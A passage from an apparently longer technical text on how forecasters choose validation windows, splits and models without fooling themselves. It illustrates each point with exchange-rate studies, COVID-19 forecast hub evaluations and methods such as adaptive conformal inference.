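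Forecasters can also make the mistake of choosing the length of a rolling training window after seeing the scores. Studies of monthly exchange rates had used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, for example, and each usually reported only one. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated series of 200 observations and searched all windows from 30 to 170. Tests at the 5 percent level then gave false findings 17.5 to 25.3 percent of the time, depending on the type of test. Trying only five windows raised the rate above 13 percent.

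Their solution is to compute the test statistic for every window in a range and use either the largest value or the average, with critical values that account for the search. They recommend windows from 15 to 85 percent of the sample. Fixing this range in advance matters, because an analyst could otherwise search over ranges instead of windows.

Testing many window lengths and correcting for the search raises the threshold for a finding, but it can also strengthen a result by revealing predictability that a single arbitrary window misses, which matters most when relationships change. Rossi and Inoue tested two economic models of exchange rates against a forecast of no change, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008. With a 120-month window, the model based on inflation and economic output did significantly better than the no-change forecast for Canada and the United Kingdom, and the model based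 on interest rates did so for Canada and Italy. When they used tests that covered all windows, they found more evidence for the models, mostly at shorter windows. They warn that their correction covers only the choice of window, so a researcher who tries many countries and models can still find false successes.

Both papers plot their results for every split date or window length, so readers can see whether the reported choice was typical. The hospital forecaster could do the same by plotting the error difference between models A and B for every cutoff from week 52 to week 96. If A is ahead almost throughout, the choice of cutoff hardly matters. If A leads only when the window includes one particular month, the forecaster should look at what happened in that month. Because the windows overlap, a long run of points favouring A isn't repeated confirmation.

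### Diebold's objection to holding out data

Francis Diebold, co-author of the Diebold–Mariano test, argues in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that researchers often use the test to compare models, although it was meant for comparing forecasts. Analysts can compare models with simpler and more convincing procedures that use the full sample.

The argument has a mathematical basis. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed that in large samples the hold-out test is closely related to the Wald test, a standard full-sample test of whether coefficients are zero. Let $T(\rho)$ be the larger model's reduction in total squared error after the split, divided by the noise variance, where $\rho$ is the share of the data before the split. With $q$ extra predictors and constant noise variance,

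$$T(\rho)\approx W_{\text{all}}-W_{\text{train}}+q\log\rho .$$

Here $W_{\text{all}}$ and $W_{\text{train}}$ are the Wald statistics for the whole record and the first training window. The hold-out test subtracts the evidence in the training window, so its power comes entirely from the data after the split, as Diebold explains in a blog post. In the earlier example, the full-sample test would detect the useful predictor 85 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a test on the last tenth.

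This objection is convincing when the relationship is stable, the analyst chose the models before looking at the data, and the question is whether an extra predictor has any effect. It does not apply to the Forecast Hubs' comparisons of submitted forecasts, the kind of comparison Diebold and Mariano designed their test for. Many of the teams' models also aren't special cases of one another, and some forecasts involve human judgement, so there may be no full-sample test to run.

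Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish between a model's accuracy with perfectly known coefficients and its accuracy with coefficients estimated from the available data. A forecaster may be interested in either. Suppose the true average of a series is 0.05 noise standard deviations above zero. Forecasting zero adds 0.0025 times the noise variance to the expected squared error, while using an average estimated from 100 observations adds 0.01 times the noise variance. Although the true average isn't zero, forecasting zero is more accurate until there are 400 observations.

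Changing data weaken the objection further, because a full-sample test can be dominated by a relationship that no longer exists. Suppose a search term predicted admissions for 80 weeks and then stopped working. If its estimated coefficient was typically four standard errors from zero after 80 weeks, it would still be about 3.5 standard errors away after 104. The full-sample test would strongly support a predictor that had been useless for 24 weeks, while a hold-out test on those weeks would show no benefit from it. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) similarly argue in *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, that repeated hold-out tests can reveal when a method works and when it fails.

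They also defend hold-out tests as protection against false successes when an analyst tries many models. Fitting a regression with $k$ worthless predictors reduces the squared error on its training data by an average of $k$ times the noise variance. On a new sample of the same size, the fitted regression increases the error by the same amount on average. Worthless predictors are therefore much less likely to appear useful on new data.

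Hansen and Timmermann simulated a search over every regression with a given number of predictors, using 50 observations and only worthless predictors. With 25 predictors to choose from, the best regression beat the benchmark by a seemingly significant margin more than 70 percent of the time on the training data. On new data, the chance of a false success with four-predictor regressions reached 5 percent only when the predictors came from a pool of 20, which allows 4,845 regressions. Testing on new data gives less protection if the test compensates larger models for their estimation error, as some tests do, and it does not protect against a search over the split itself.

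### A split chosen for its result

Some researchers openly choose a split by its result, and for a good reason. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for testing how well machine learning methods cope with gradual change. For each dataset, they considered splits that put 40 to 80 percent of the data before the cutoff, trained a standard model on each, and chose the split with the largest gap between accuracy on held-out examples from the training years and accuracy on later years.

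In one task, a model identified the gender of American high school students from yearbook photographs. After training on photographs from 1930 to 1970, it was correct on 98.0 percent of held-out photographs from those years but only 79.5 percent of later ones. Across the benchmark's six tasks, scores fell by 4 to 18.5 points.

This rule suits a stress test, because a benchmark where accuracy barely changed at the cutoff could not show which methods resist change. But the gaps overstate the loss a user should typically expect. Suppose the true gaps at five possible cutoffs are 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 points. The rule selects the cutoff with the 12-point gap, although the average is 8. Chance adds to the overstatement, because the rule tends to select a cutoff where the later examples happened to be unusually hard for the standard model. Yao and colleagues also accepted only datasets with a substantial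 drop in performance, so their results are weak evidence of how often models deteriorate over time.

Choosing the split by the standard model's gap should, if anything, slightly disadvantage that model in comparisons with other methods. The finding that none of the other methods was consistently more robust is therefore more convincing.

The benchmark also has a rolling-origin evaluation, which better estimates a typical loss. For yearbook photographs, it scores each model on the next ten years. Yao and colleagues report both the average and the worst score over those periods, so a reader can distinguish ordinary deterioration from the hardest case.

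### Overfitting to the validation window

Choosing the best of many models has the same effect as choosing the best of many splits. Suppose 2,000 models all have a true average error of 20 admissions, and their validation scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging 11 independent weekly errors with a standard deviation of 10 would produce about this much noise. The best model's score will on average be about 3.4 standard deviations too low, so the model will appear to have an error of about 10. With 20 models, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too low, giving an apparent error of about 14.

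The bias is smaller when the models are similar, as many of the 2,000 programs in each of ERA's searches probably were. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. For $r=0.9$, the best of 2,000 scores is only about 1.1 standard deviations too good.

In practice, some models really are better than others, and validation helps to find them. Suppose the models' true errors are normally distributed around 20 with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are then as follows:

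| Models compared | Standard deviation of noise | Winner's validation score | Winner's true error | Lowest true error of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 14.1 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 9.1 | 18.9 | 16.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.6 |

The larger search finds a slightly better model but gives a much more misleading score. If conditions stay the same, a separate test window will correct the score, because the luck that helped the winner in validation doesn't carry over. In the second row, the test score would average 18.9 instead of 9.1, but the forecaster would still be using a model with an error of 18.9 when one with an error of 16.6 was available.

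Choosing a better model requires less noisy validation scores. Halving the noise lowers the winner's true error from 18.9 to 18.1, but takes four times as many independent weeks. If the forecaster instead scored all 2,000 models on the test window and switched to the one that did best there, the test window would become a second validation window, and its best score would also be too optimistic.

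When data are too scarce for a separate test window, the forecaster can repeat the selection at every origin of a rolling-origin evaluation. The average score then reflects the accuracy lost to wrong choices. It remains a fair estimate only if the forecaster doesn't try several selection procedures and report the best.

### Fixing the design in advance

The simplest protection is to write down the evaluation plan before seeing any scores. The plan should specify the models, cutoff, horizons, error measure, data vintage used for scoring and treatment of missing forecasts. Even the 20 percent rule has some value, because a forecaster who commits to it beforehand cannot move the cutoff to favour a model.

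Preregistration, or depositing a dated plan in a public registry, works best when the outcomes don't exist yet. A plan for testing on past data offers weaker protection, because the forecaster may already know when the waves came and which kinds of model handled them well.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19* (Bracher et al., 2021) evaluated weekly forecasts of cases and deaths for Germany and Poland, which thirteen teams submitted over ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December 2020. The forecasts reached up to four weeks ahead, but the evaluation concentrated on the first two weeks because those forecasts depended less on changes in public health restrictions. The organisers made this choice before seeing the scores, so readers had less reason to suspect them of leaving out embarrassing results.

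The combined forecasts did well but did not clearly beat the best individual models. If the organisers had been free to change the period or the error measure afterwards, they might have found a version in which the combination won. Preregistration prevented this, but it could not make ten weeks of one wave representative of the pandemic. It also does not correct a plan with the wrong horizon or too short a test.

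A forecaster who has committed to a plan can still explore other cutoffs and models, as long as they report these results separately from the planned ones and say how many alternatives they tried. If an unplanned comparison suggests that another model is better, the forecaster can name that model in the next plan and test it on future weeks.

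## When the epidemic changes after the validation window

Suppose daily cases have grown by exactly 5 percent a day for two months. A forecaster fits a constant growth rate to all but the last two weeks, validates the model on those two weeks and finds no error at all. Then cases begin to fall by 5 percent a day. For every 1,000 daily cases on the forecast date, the model predicts

$$1{,}000\times1.05^{14}=1{,}980$$

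two weeks later, but the actual number is

$$1{,}000\times0.95^{14}=488.$$

The forecast is four times too high. Even if growth lasts another week before the decline starts, the actual number is 983, about half the forecast.

The forecaster kept the training and validation data apart, used no later information and tried only one model. A longer or shorter validation window, or a rolling origin, would also have given an error of zero, because every stretch of the growth phase has the same growth rate. The drift bound used earlier to set the length of a validation window doesn't help either. It requires a limit on how fast the model's expected error can change, and a limit estimated during steady growth would be far too low.

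Validation during the growth phase can favour the model that forecasts worse once cases start to fall. Suppose one version estimates the growth rate from the last 7 days and another from the last 28. If the counts are slightly noisy, the 28-day version scores better during growth because it averages out more noise. A week after cases start to fall, the 7-day version estimates the rate of decline correctly, but the 28-day version still estimates growth of 2.4 percent a day. For every 1,000 current cases, the 28-day version therefore predicts 1,395 two weeks later, while the 7-day version predicts 488.

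### Changes with and without a precedent

An epidemic series can change direction because people become more cautious, governments impose or lift restrictions, immunity builds up or fades, or a new variant spreads faster. Forecasts can also contribute if people stay at home after seeing a forecast of rising deaths.

Reported case counts can also change when the number of infections doesn't. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) note in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that the definition of a reported case varied between states and over time, partly because of laboratory capacity and home testing. Suppose infections stay constant, but the share that reaches the official count falls from 40 to 20 percent over four weeks as people switch to home tests. Reported cases then fall by 16 percent a week, and a model trained on them will forecast a continuing decline. Changes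 in reporting requirements have similar effects, as in May 2024, when US hospitals were no longer required to report admissions.

Virus levels in sewage don't depend on who gets tested, but the measurements can still change when the number of infections doesn't. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) reports that the national network grew from 209 sampling sites in September 2020 to over 1,500 in December 2022. New variants can also change how much virus an infected person sheds.

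Some of these changes recur. A two-year record may contain several waves, two winters and two sets of holiday reporting delays, so the forecaster can check how a model behaved when earlier waves changed direction. Other changes have no precedent in the record, such as the first vaccination campaign, the first variant that evades immunity or the first switch to home testing. Many fall in between. The Delta wave rose and fell like earlier waves, but a forecaster could not have learned its speed from them.

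When there is no precedent, the forecaster has to rely on assumptions built into the model. In a simple epidemic model, each infected person infects $R_0 s$ others, where $s$ is the share of the population still susceptible. If $R_0=1.5$, infections peak when a third of the population is immune. Such a model can predict a turning point even when fitted only to data from the growth phase. But the predicted timing depends on how many infections went unreported. If 10 percent of people have had a confirmed infection, the immune share might be 20 percent, with the peak still to come, or 40 percent, with the peak already past.

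### COVID-19 forecasts in rising and falling waves

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's archive shows how accurate real forecasts were during these changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The Hub's ensemble had an average WIS 39 percent lower than the baseline's, and its 95 percent ranges contained the outcome 90 percent of the time.

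These averages don't show that, in waves with rapid change, the models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained it at least 95 percent of the time, but only because they were very wide.

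The best model also changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next. Cramer and colleagues divided the period into four phases, and only the ensemble and one individual model ranked in the top three in three of them. A forecaster who picked the best model in one phase would often have had a mediocre one in the next. The Hub's performance-based weights had the same weakness, as described earlier.

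Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases made by 24 teams between July 2020 and December 2021. At state level, only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. The paper's abstract says that most case forecasts beat it, but the paper's results don't support this. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95 percent ranges contained the outcome. In the last case forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, the ensemble's ranges missed the outcome in most places at every horizon.

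Forecasters were often one phase behind the epidemic. Lopez and colleagues used the estimated reproduction number to label each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or lowest point. Teams most often predicted an increase for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and often predicted a further decline for weeks at the lowest point. Data revisions don't explain the differences between phases, because the results barely changed when Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised counts.

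Deaths were probably easier to forecast because they follow cases. Nearly all the death models used case counts as an input, so they could detect a turn in the epidemic before it showed up in deaths. Case forecasters had no equally reliable early signal.

Lopez and colleagues also found that the baseline beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases, although it always predicts no change. It did so because its ranges were wider. In the opening example, suppose model A gives an 80 percent range of 1,800 to 2,180 cases and a flat baseline gives 500 to 2,000. Their interval scores, where lower is better, are as follows:

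| Outcome | Model A | Flat baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues (1,980 cases) | 380 | 1,500 |
| Cases turn at once (488 cases) | 13,500 | 1,620 |

Model A has the better expected score only if the chance of a turn is below 8.6 percent. A validation window that contains only growth makes that chance look like zero, so the forecaster would choose A and its narrow range.

LNQ-ens1, the case forecasting model with the best scores, combined three machine learning models. Its team chose the weights by hand each week, based on performance the week before. At the national, state and county levels, at least 90 percent of its 95 percent ranges contained the outcome. However, the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so nobody knows whether a one-week validation window would have worked in the Delta and Omicron waves.

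Comparisons of international models looked more encouraging. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models with global coverage. For forecasts released in July 2020, the median error in deaths rose from 1.8 percent at one week to 24.6 percent at twelve weeks. At six weeks it was 6.3 percent in high-income countries and 34.8 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The published version (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported median errors of 7 to 13 percent at six weeks for seven models' October releases.

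A median error can hide large misses at turning points, though. If a model is off by 5 percent in 60 percent of its forecasts and by a factor of four in the rest, its median error is 5 percent. July and October 2020 are also only two dates in the pandemic, and a model's error at either one may differ from its error in the next wave.

### A model tuned on the last 14 days

*Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google model that extends a standard epidemic model by letting its infection and death rates vary with data such as mobility and public restrictions. To tune it for a 14-day forecast, Arık, Li and colleagues held out the most recent 14 days, tried 400 combinations of settings (including how strongly to favour recent data) and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They then added the held-out days to the training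 data and continued training.

In a separate test on three forecast dates, leaving out this last step made the average error 2.5 to 3.3 times as large.

Arık and colleagues published results for seven weekly forecast dates and scored each forecast against the counts reported 14 days later. On 23 June, for example, they could have known the error of the 9 June forecast, which covered the same 14 days that the 23 June model used for validation. The table compares the average error in deaths per state for each pair of forecasts made 14 days apart.

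| Forecast date | Error of the forecast made 14 days earlier | Error of the new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2020 | 35.8 | 32.8 |
| 9 June | 29.4 | 28.8 |
| 16 June | 32.8 | 31.4 |
| 23 June | 28.8 | 63.8 |
| 30 June | 31.4 | 46.5 |

On the first three dates, the previous error was within about 10 percent of the next one. On 23 June the error more than doubled. The four competing models' errors also rose, by 38 to 100 percent, between the forecasts of 16 and 23 June. The cause was therefore probably a change in the epidemic or the data, not a fault in one model's tuning. The validation scores were probably even more optimistic than the middle column, because each was the best of 400.

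The comparison with other models also depended on the date. Google's model had the lowest error on four of the seven dates, but a simpler epidemic model called YYG had a slightly lower average error over all seven (37.8 against 38.4).

Google's team later tested a further developed version of the model on outcomes that had not happened yet. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021) reports daily 28-day forecasts for the United States and Japan over eight weeks, ending on 9 January 2021. The team compared the errors with those from retrospective training on earlier dates. For cumulative deaths and cases in both countries, the average percentage error in the live test was at most 1.3 percent above the retrospective one.

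The retrospective forecasts used corrected data, which should have made them look better than real forecasts, so such a small gap is a good result. But errors in cumulative counts are a weak test, because most of the total is already known on the forecast date. If 250,000 people have died and 50,000 more die in the next four weeks, a forecast that misses the new deaths by 20 percent misses the total by only 3.3 percent. In the live test, the average error for US states was 5.4 percent for cumulative deaths, 24.2 percent for new deaths, and 37.8 percent for new cases.

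The eight weeks also covered only part of one winter wave. Arık and colleagues point out that performance changed little in early January 2021, when new variants began to emerge. This is weak evidence that the model could forecast well during a new variant's spread, because a variant has little effect on national counts until it causes a large share of infections. Michigan's Alpha wave, for example, came in March and April.

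During the live test, software bugs and problems with data sources also prevented the system from producing a forecast on 7 of the 56 days in the United States and 12 of the 56 in Japan, a kind of failure that a hold-out score does not measure.

### Many forecast dates, but few regimes

A long rolling-origin evaluation covers more kinds of change than a single validation block. Alhassan and colleagues forecast virus levels in US wastewater from 133 weekly origins between March 2022 and September 2024. At each origin, they fitted 11 models to the latest 10 weeks of data and forecast one to four weeks ahead for the whole country and four regions.

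At the national level, ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates from recent values and errors, had the lowest average WIS one week ahead. Three and four weeks ahead, an equally weighted combination of three epidemic curves did better:

| Weeks ahead | WIS of ARIMA | WIS of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The pattern varied by region. In the South, ARIMA had the lowest average error even at four weeks, while in the Northeast its error at three weeks was about 50 percent larger than the combination's. These differences may partly reflect the sampling networks in each region. Scores for the leading models also overlapped considerably from week to week.

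Errors were larger when virus levels were high. Alhassan and colleagues caution that this is partly because higher levels produce larger absolute errors. To tell whether the models really got worse in surges, a forecaster would have to divide each model's error by a baseline's error in the same phase, but the study reports such ratios only as averages over all 133 dates.

The study's forecasting task was also easier than live forecasting in one respect, because all the data came from a single October 2024 release, which may have included later revisions. The study used a 10-week window throughout, so its results can't show whether a shorter one would have adapted faster after the epidemic changed direction.

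Weekly forecasts made around the same peak would have shared much of their error, so the 133 origins provide fewer than 133 independent tests of how models respond to change. If the period contained six waves, for example, it tested the models on only six peaks.

### Validation blocks from each phase

The forecaster can make sure that the validation data include growth, peak and decline. With 104 weeks of hospital admissions, this means making rolling-origin forecasts through every wave in the record and averaging the scores separately for each phase. Suppose three models have the following average errors in admissions:

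| Model | Growth | Peak | Decline | Average | Worst phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 42 | 20 | 24.0 | 42 |
| B | 20 | 29 | 24 | 24.3 | 29 |
| C | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27.0 | 27 |

A would win by a wide margin if the validation window fell in the growth phase. In the separate scores, its advantage disappears when the wave peaks.

To use the table, the forecaster needs a rough estimate of how likely each phase is in the forecast period. If there is a 60 percent chance of growth, 25 percent of a peak and 15 percent of decline, A's expected error is 19.5 and B's is 22.9. If the chances of growth and a peak are swapped, A's expected error is 30.7 and B's is 26.0. Averaging all weeks equally amounts to assuming that the chance of each phase equals its share of the weeks in the record.

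Evaluating models only on the weeks when the trend changed is risky because, as Cramer and colleagues warn, it may reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, even when none occur. Suppose 5 of 50 weeks are turning points. A model that always predicts a turn misses by 15 admissions in those weeks and by 40 in the others, while a model that extends the trend misses by 60 at turning points and by 10 otherwise. The first model's error at turning points is a quarter of the second's, but its average error over all 50 weeks is 37.5 admissions, compared with 15 for the second.

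The problem arises because nobody knows on the forecast date which weeks will be turning points. The forecaster can avoid it by grouping forecasts by what was known on that date, such as whether admissions had risen for three weeks in a row. Lopez and colleagues labelled weeks by what happened in them, so their results show where forecasts failed but are less suitable for choosing a model for a particular phase. Weighting all phases by their probabilities, as in the example, also avoids rewarding false alarms, provided the probabilities are reasonable.

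A related design scores a model from every training cutoff on every period. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange these scores in a matrix,

$$M_{ij}=\text{performance of the model trained through period } i \text{ on data from period } j.$$

The entries with $j>i$ are forecasts of later periods. For the hospital, eight blocks of 13 weeks would give 28 of them. Each row shows how quickly a model becomes outdated, and each column shows whether a period was hard to forecast for every version or only for versions trained before some change.

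Holzinger and Colletti applied the method to yearbook photographs, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The models with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training period tended to deteriorate fastest, because the details they relied on were often the ones that changed most. Models built on pretrained networks started with lower accuracy but declined more slowly. Although none of these tests involved epidemic forecasts, the result is a reason for caution when a model scores only slightly higher than others on data that resemble its training data. An epidemic forecaster shouldn't treat the entries with $j\le i$ as forecasts, because the training data also cover those periods.

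Both designs depend on the record containing earlier examples of the change to come. Two years of data may contain only two or three waves. If the next change is the first of its kind, neither table has a row that represents it.

### Choosing for the worst block as well as the average

A forecaster who cannot estimate the probability of each phase may prefer a model with no very bad phase. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HyperTime*, propose a two-step rule for choosing a model's settings. Using validation sets from $K$ different periods, they calculate the average loss and the worst loss for each candidate:

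$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,\qquad L_{\text{worst}}=\max_k L_k.$$

They keep the candidates whose average is within a tolerance $\kappa$ of the best average, and among those they choose the one with the lowest worst loss.

With the three hospital models and a tolerance of 5 percent, a model qualifies if its average error is at most 25.2. Models A and B qualify, and the rule picks B because its worst error is 29, compared with 42 for A. Minimising only the worst error would pick C, whose average error is 12.5 percent higher than A's. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the value used in the paper's experiments, only A qualifies, so the rule picks the same model as minimising the average error would.

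Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on tasks such as predicting ships' power use, city temperatures and electricity prices, and it had the lowest average loss on all three of these datasets. On the electricity data, the loss was 0.165, compared with 0.170 for the default settings and 0.174 for the best of three ordinary tuning methods. Ordinary tuning did worse than the default settings on two of the three datasets, which shows that choosing settings by validation score can make predictions worse when conditions change.

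Part of the gain came from the choice of validation data. The standard tuning method that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely used shuffled validation sets, and it also improved when they gave it sets from separate periods instead. Some differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and none of these three tasks involved an epidemic.

The theory behind the rule assumes that one of the past validation periods resembles the future more than the others do, but the forecaster doesn't need to know which. If the future is worse than any of those periods, the worst past loss does not limit how large the next loss can be. The worst loss is also sensitive to luck and bad data, so a single week with a reporting backlog could determine the choice. If a model's true error is 25 in each of three phases and the scores contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, its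 worst score will average about 27.5.

For epidemic forecasts, the validation scores should come from rolling origins within each phase. The cross-validation version of the method trains on data from after the validation period, so a model could be trained on data about a variant and then scored on a period before that variant appeared.

### Testing whether the better model has changed

Averaging errors over several phases can hide a change in which model is more accurate. Suppose model A misses by 5 fewer admissions than model B for 26 weeks, then by 5 more for the next 26. Their average errors over the year are equal, so the Diebold–Mariano test detects no difference.

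Giacomini and Rossi proposed a test for this situation in 2010. It averages the difference in loss $d_j$ over a window of $m$ weeks, moves the window through the record and scales each result by an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the variability of the differences:

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j\,\text{in window } t} d_j .$$

If $F_t$ goes beyond a critical value at any point, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate throughout. The critical value is higher than the usual 1.96 because the test uses many windows. At the 5 percent level, it is about 2.8 when each window covers half the record and about 3.4 when each window covers a tenth.

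Suppose the weekly differences in the example have a standard deviation of 7 over the year. With a 26-week window, the largest value of the test statistic is $5\sqrt{26}/7=3.6$ if the weeks are independent, so the test detects that the models were not equally accurate. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the value drops to about 2.1, and the test misses a real reversal.

The test compares the models' past performance and does not predict which will be better next month. It is also slow to show a recent change. With a 26-week window, the average doesn't begin to favour B until 13 weeks after B becomes the better model, and by then the wave may be over. A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier and has a higher critical value. The forecaster should choose the window's length before looking at the results, for the reasons given in the discussion of searching over splits.

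The mathematics also assumes that each model is fitted to a fixed amount of past data, such as a rolling 52-week window, so it does not cover a model whose training window keeps growing.

### Widening the ranges after a miss

The forecaster can adjust the forecast ranges as errors come in, instead of trying to select a model that will stay accurate after the next change. Gibbs and Candès published a simple method for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. Conformal methods set the width of a range from the size of past errors. For example, a 95 percent range extends far enough from the forecast to have covered about 95 percent of past outcomes.

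The adaptive version changes the target after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the miss rate the forecaster wants, such as 0.05, and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to build the range at time $t$. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next range. Each outcome inside the range narrows it slightly.

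The method needs no assumption about how the epidemic changes. Gibbs and Candès proved that over $T$ forecasts the actual miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This guarantee is weak for a weekly epidemic series. With $\gamma=0.05$ and $\alpha_1=0.05$, the limit is 38 percentage points after 52 weeks, compared with 1.8 points after three years of daily forecasts.

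Choosing $\gamma$ is also difficult with so few forecasts. At $\gamma=0.005$, a value that Gibbs and Candès used, four misses in a row turn a 95 percent range into a 96.9 percent range, which is only about 10 percent wider if errors follow a normal distribution. At $\gamma=0.05$, one miss turns a 95 percent range into a 99.75 percent range, and a second makes $\alpha_t$ negative. The range is then infinitely wide, and $\alpha_t$ takes 18 weeks without a miss to return to zero.

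The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole period. Suppose the ranges miss three times in a year, all during a six-week surge. The miss rate for the year is under 6 percent, close to the target, but during the surge it is 50 percent. Similarly, nearly every team's ranges for the case forecasts were most reliable when cases were at their lowest.

The forecaster also learns of a miss only once the outcome is reported. If cases peak on the day a 14-day forecast is made, the forecaster won't know that it missed for two weeks, or longer if reports are delayed. All forecasts made in the meantime have ranges based on errors from the growth phase. In the opening example, these ranges would have zero width because every past error was zero.

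If the record contains earlier waves, the forecaster can widen the ranges before the first miss by including errors from past peaks. When admissions have been rising for several weeks, the range can reflect the model's errors at the same stage of previous waves, including waves that were about to turn. Three past waves give only a rough idea of the uncertainty, but using them is safer than leaving out turning points altogether.
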